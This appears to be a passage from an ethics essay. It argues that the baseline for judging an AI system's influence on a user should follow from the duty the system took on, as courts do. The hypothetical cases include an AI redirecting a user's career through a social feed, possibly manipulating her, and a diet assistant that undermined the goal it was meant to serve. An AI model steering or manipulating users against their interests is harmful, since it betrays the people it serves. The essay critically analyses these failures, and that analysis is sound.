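Courts use counterfactuals without claiming that any one of them is naturally the right one. When a surgeon botches an operation, the court compares the result with what proper care would have achieved, not with what would have happened if the surgeon hadn't operated. When someone breaks a contract, courts usually compare the result with what would have happened if they had kept it. The defendant's duty determines the comparison, and both sides can argue openly about what that duty was.

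This gives a reason to choose between Ines's baselines. If the company sold her careers advice, it makes sense to compare its product with a competent human adviser. If the company ran a social feed that she opened to see her friends' photographs, it had no right to redirect her career, and a feed that did not address careers is a better comparison. A rival's product is a poor baseline in either case, because a whole industry can be careless in the same way.

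Teaching and therapy are no longer a problem, since a tutor's duty is to teach. This is why Kanwal and Tran's suggestion of a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system makes sense. An adviser's duties can also reflect earlier constraints. Joan's AI should be compared with an adviser who would have told her about the hospital that trains women, even if she had stopped asking. We also don't need to find anyone's context-free preferences, just as a judge can compensate an injured pianist for a lost career without believing that the pianist's true self was a performer.

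The drawback is that we can no longer use the baseline to work out what the AI ought to have done. We have to decide that first, and can then use the counterfactual to see what difference the AI's failure made. People who disagree about whether a companion chatbot should encourage its users to see their friends will choose different baselines, and even a perfect simulator won't settle their disagreement.

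None of these replies gives the no-influence self authority over what a person may do now. Comparing Ines with the accountant she would have remained can help to show what the AI caused, and a designer might use that accountant's preferences to keep the system from manipulating Ines. But those preferences give no one the right to stop Ines from applying for her next nursing job. She may have good reasons for her new career, and she will have to do the work.

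Alice's assistant took on the task of helping her eat better, so it should be compared with an assistant that gave her that help, rather than with no assistant. Figures on how quickly people usually give up on diets are therefore a weak defence. A personal trainer who is paid to train a client and then talks her out of exercising can't excuse himself by pointing out that most people quit. She can complain about what he did even if she is now free not to exercise.
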